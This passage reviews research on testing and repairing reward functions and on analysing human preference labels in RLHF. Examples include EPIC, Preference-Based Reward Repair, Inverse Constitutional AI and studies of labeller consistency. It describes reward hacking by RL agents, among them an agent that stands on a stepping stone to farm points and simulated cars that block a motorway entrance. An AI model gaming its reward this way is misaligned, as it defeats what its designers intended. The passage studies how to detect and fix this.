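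Gleave and colleagues point out that testing a reward function by training an agent on it can make a good function look bad if training fails, or a bad one look good if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A and seems perfectly aligned, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. In another example, two reward functions lead to the same route past a cliff when the agent never slips, but to different routes when it sometimes does. EPIC measures a distance of 0.27 between these two functions without any training.

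#### Using what the agent does to repair the reward

Developers who see bad behaviour usually adjust the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this process. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with an imperfect, human-written reward function and a reference policy, which can be mediocre.

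1. The system trains a policy on the current reward function.
2. Labellers compare complete attempts by this policy with attempts by the reference policy.
3. The system learns a correction and adds it to the original reward function.
4. It trains a new policy on the result and repeats the process.

The loss discourages two kinds of unnecessary change. If the original function ranks a pair of attempts correctly, the loss penalises any correction to either score. If it ranks them wrongly, the loss penalises corrections to the preferred attempt's score, so the system tends to lower the score of the worse one. The researchers chose this design because people who write reward functions often over-reward behaviour that an agent can exploit. The penalties shrink over time in case that assumption is wrong.

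Suppose someone gives the stepping stone a reward of +1 instead of −1. The trained agent stands there for 102 steps and earns 102 points, while a reference policy that completes one round in that time earns 21. Labellers prefer the round, so the system lowers the stepping stone's score. Lowering it by more than about 0.8 reverses the ranking, although fully correcting the error would require lowering it by 2. The repaired reward function can therefore train a good agent without matching the true reward.

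Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with known flaws in their reward functions. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for high average speed blocked a motorway entrance to keep other traffic out. With the number of labels available, repairing the reward function worked at least as well as every alternative, including learning one from scratch, in all four tasks. All the labels were simulated from the true reward. In a task about giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, training for longer on the repaired function eventually made the policy worse, so a repair that works at first needs checking after further training.

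They also prove that, if labels follow regret without errors and other conditions hold, the repaired policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. In their experiments, however, the labels followed total reward. They used complete attempts partly to reduce problems from choosing the wrong preference model.

### When nobody knows the true reward

Outside benchmarks, a developer has to replace the true reward with something else, and each substitute has its own weakness.

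| Test | Substitute for the true reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC or STARC | Another learned reward function | Errors that both functions share |
| Alignment coefficient | A person's ranking of varied behaviour | Behaviour that is not in the ranking |
| Verification questions | A person's comparisons and a list of features | Anything the features leave out |
| Best loop | Knowing how the task should end | Errors that don't create a loop |
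| Training and inspection | Someone who recognises bad behaviour | Errors that appear only in other environments |

The loop check is a sensible first step because it needs no new labels. Training an agent in a simulator can then reveal behaviour that nobody thought to record. Adding that behaviour to the ranking makes a flawed reward function less likely to get a high alignment coefficient, because the ranking now includes what the reward function encourages. EPIC and STARC are most useful for finding where reward models disagree, which shows where to collect more human judgments.

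Every test that relies on people's judgements also needs comparisons in which judging results and judging decisions give the same answer, such as complete attempts from the same starting point in a task without chance. If the task involves chance, people need to see many attempts by each policy or know the odds.

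## Finding which values the labels and the reward model express

Nobody knows the true reward behind people's judgements of text, so researchers describe in words which qualities labellers prefer and check whether the reward model gives higher scores to replies with those qualities. They have extracted written principles from labels, looked for features that predict the labels, and asked labellers for their reasons. No one appears to have tested whether any of these methods can distinguish replies that labellers chose for their results from replies they chose as better decisions, so for now we can only judge this from how each method works.

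### Compressing labels into principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge replies. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with the labels and looks for a short constitution that would let a language model reproduce them.

1. A language model reads two replies and the label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
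2. The system groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group and drops the others.
4. For each remaining principle, a language model goes through the pairs and decides which reply the principle favours, or that it doesn't apply. The system compares these verdicts with the labels.
5. The system discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, and keeps the top few.

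This ranking favours broad principles over accurate ones. The researchers tested principles on 7,490 labels from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. A principle favouring overly long replies applied to 97% of the pairs and matched the label in 58% of those. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to 18% and matched the label in 72% of those. The length principle ranks higher because it has about 1,100 more correct verdicts than wrong ones, compared with about 570 for the list principle.

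A language model that already shares most people's tastes can reproduce many labels without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, and extracted a constitution from half of the reversed labels. On the other half, GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed labels with the constitution and 34% without it. The constitution therefore contained information about the labels, but its few sentences could not account for all of them.

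The principles inferred from the labels may not be the ones labellers used. Someone who prefers a long reply may like the extra information rather than the length. Findeis and colleagues point out that their method finds correlations, not causes, and that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well.

This is a particular problem when trying to tell whether labels judge results or decisions. The language model in the first step can propose a principle about results only if its input includes how the advice turned out, and ordinary pairs of replies don't include that. Even if they did, good decisions usually lead to better results, so the two principles would usually favour the same reply. Suppose they conflict in one pair in 20, and labellers judge decisions without error. The principle about decisions would match every label, and the one about results would match 95%. In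 a test set of 65 pairs, which Findeis and colleagues used in their main AlpacaEval experiment, the principles would conflict in only about three. The system might also group the two principles together because they sound alike, and then drop one at random before testing either.

### Features that predict the labels

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examine the replies before the labels. They distinguish measurable preferences, the ways the two replies in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the labels. If both replies in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't show whether people value politeness, however many there are.

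1. The system turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild these differences from a few features at a time, finds 32 features. About four of them are active in a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the two agree better than chance.
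3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the probability that labellers choose a reply, with length held constant.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some results for four of them. LMArena is a public website where users compare chatbots, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Community Alignment contains conversations about values.

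| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in the chance that labellers choose it |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
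| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

LMArena users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, while the HH-RLHF labellers preferred replies that didn't go along with harmful requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on conflicting labels. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels for the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a set of safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, without reducing its accuracy on other subjects. They also report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the unsafe preferences in LMArena.

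A fine-tuned reward model predicts labels better than guessing does, and predicting from the features gave 67% of that improvement on average. The rest of what the reward model uses to predict labels is still undescribed.

The sustainability result shows how a feature can predict labels without being what labellers cared about. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that the Community Alignment labellers tended to reject responses about sustainability because the subject wasn't relevant to what people had asked. Opposition to protecting the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labellers described themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who want to know about it.

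Some labellers in this dataset explained in writing why they chose a reply, and the system had not seen their explanations. Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare 5,000 of these explanations with the active features. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the same number of inactive features. The features are clearly related to the reasons people give, but many of the matches could be due to chance.

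The preference for direct advice over clarifying questions is the finding most relevant to the difference between results and decisions. Labellers may have preferred the advice because it helped at once, or because they thought the request was clear enough that asking was a mistake. The feature can't separate these explanations, because it describes what the reply does and both predict the same label. The method also leaves out the user's request, because including it did not improve predictions. Whether asking was a good decision depends on how ambiguous the request was, which the method can detect only if the replies reveal it.

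### Asking labellers for their reasons

A developer can also ask people to explain their choices. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses the example of a person choosing between mushrooms. If the person says colour and shape mattered, a system can infer that weight probably didn't.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a simulated robot that drives around obstacles to a goal. Labellers made 350 comparisons between routes with the same start, goal and obstacles. Each time, they picked the better route and ticked one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness".

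The reward model is a small neural network with two outputs. One gives a reward for each step, and the other gives the probability that a labeller would tick each reason for the whole route. Both use the same internal layer, so learning to predict the reasons also changes the rewards. The network minimises

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels, with rewards summed over the route, and $L_{\text{reason}}$ is a similar loss on the ticked reasons. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a smoothing term that penalises large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. The researchers added the learned reward to a hand-written task reward and trained the robot on the total. The table gives the results when the learned reward had a weight of 0.2. The last column reports comparisons by three people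 who didn't know which version had produced each route.

| Reward model learned from | Reached the goal safely | Preferred in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Labels and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Labels and smoothing | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Labels, reasons and smoothing | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a lot in the blind comparisons without smoothing, but smoothing helped more and takes no extra work from labellers. When the learned reward had a weight of 0.1, adding reasons to smoothing raised the success rate from 75.0% to 78.3% and made almost no difference to the blind comparisons. This is weak evidence that the system learned something from the reasons that it could not have learned otherwise.

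Nayak and colleagues did not test whether the reasons people gave were true. Movva and colleagues note that people often struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately. People may also make up a plausible reason after choosing. This would be a serious problem for a reason such as "better decision", because outcome bias can lead people to judge a decision as better when it turned out well.

The reasons on the list do not separate results from decisions either. "Safe clearance" could mean that the robot stayed well away from the obstacles, or that it chose a route with room for error. The two can differ because the simulated robot's movements involve chance. A developer could easily add "better result" and "better decision" to the list, then check the answers by showing labellers two runs with the same choice of route, one lucky and one unlucky. If labellers said the lucky run showed the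 better decision, their stated reasons would not be reliable.

### Comparing the reward model with its labels

A description of the labels doesn't show what the reward model has learned from them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared labels with reward models using 21 principles that members of the public helped write. For each pair of replies, GPT-4o decided which reply each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither reply.

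The conflicts show which principles matter most to a labeller. Buyl and colleagues give each principle a weight and use the logistic formula to predict which of two conflicting principles labellers will favour. If labellers favour avoiding harm over being helpful in 73% of conflicts, the weight for avoiding harm is one point higher. The researchers calculate weights for the reward model's choices in the same way, then count the pairs of principles that the labellers and the reward model rank in opposite orders.

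They found that reward models can closely match labellers' priorities, but language models trained with those reward models may not. On HH-RLHF, when the principles agreed with each other, labellers went against them in 28.9% of cases and the three reward models in 21–23%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 66% of cases before RLHF and 67% after.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but a labeller may have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21 principles. The figures for language models are also harder to interpret, because the researchers asked the models which reply was better and did not examine replies the models wrote. GPT-4o went against the principles in less than 1% of cases, but the researchers had also used it to determine which reply each principle favoured, so the 1% figure partly measures its consistency with its own judgements.

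A reward model can also have values that did not come from its labels. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of language model affects the reward model's values. The paper uses a technique from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), in which the reward model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to a question. It compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same labels, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

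The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. After training on about 77,000 labelled pairs, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. This gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking. It became small only with roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset, and even then both models still differed from one built from Qwen, a Chinese model family. Movva and colleagues question how far results from one-word answers apply to realistic requests. Christian and colleagues reply that earlier tests with longer answers showed the same pattern.

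Researchers can also look inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with readable features built into it, including one for privacy and respect and another for calculations and programming. The researchers sort the features by whether each is more active in the replies people prefer or in the ones they reject.

None of these comparisons would reveal that a system had wrongly treated judgements of decisions as reward. The reward model that learned state value in the three-state task would pass such an audit, because it favoured the same things as the labellers.

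### Labels as survey answers

All these methods start from the labels, so they depend on how labellers understood the question. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A labeller who cares most about reducing anxiety may prefer a reassuring reply, while one who cares most about referring people to experts may prefer a reply that sends the user to a doctor. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every label as a small act of interpretation, in which the labeller must work out what the user needs, which principles apply and which should take priority.

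Developers influence these interpretations even when they give few instructions. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it largely let labellers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. OpenAI selected labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. A reward model trained on the resulting labels may reflect the preferences of the labellers the developer chose as much as what people in general want.

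D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation, because it collects and combines people's answers and also determines what a system may say. They reviewed OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how developers select and instruct labellers. They find that, by the standards of survey research, developers currently do poorly at measuring what they intend to measure (construct validity) and at defining whose views the answers represent. They also object that developers tell labellers in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or average away the disagreements that remain.

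Survey researchers often check answers by asking the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that many labels don't reflect genuine preferences, looked for repeated or very similar items in existing datasets. One person in PRISM rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, ratings for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

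Removing inconsistent labellers does not necessarily leave better verdicts. The more consistent half of the labellers rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, but someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will also be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent labellers would produce a better reward model.

Repeating a question also can't reveal that people understood it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can pass every consistency check, as can a labeller who always judges results and another who always judges decisions. To detect such differences, the researchers recommend interviewing labellers about how they understand the criteria and using statistical tests that show whether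 an item works differently for different groups.
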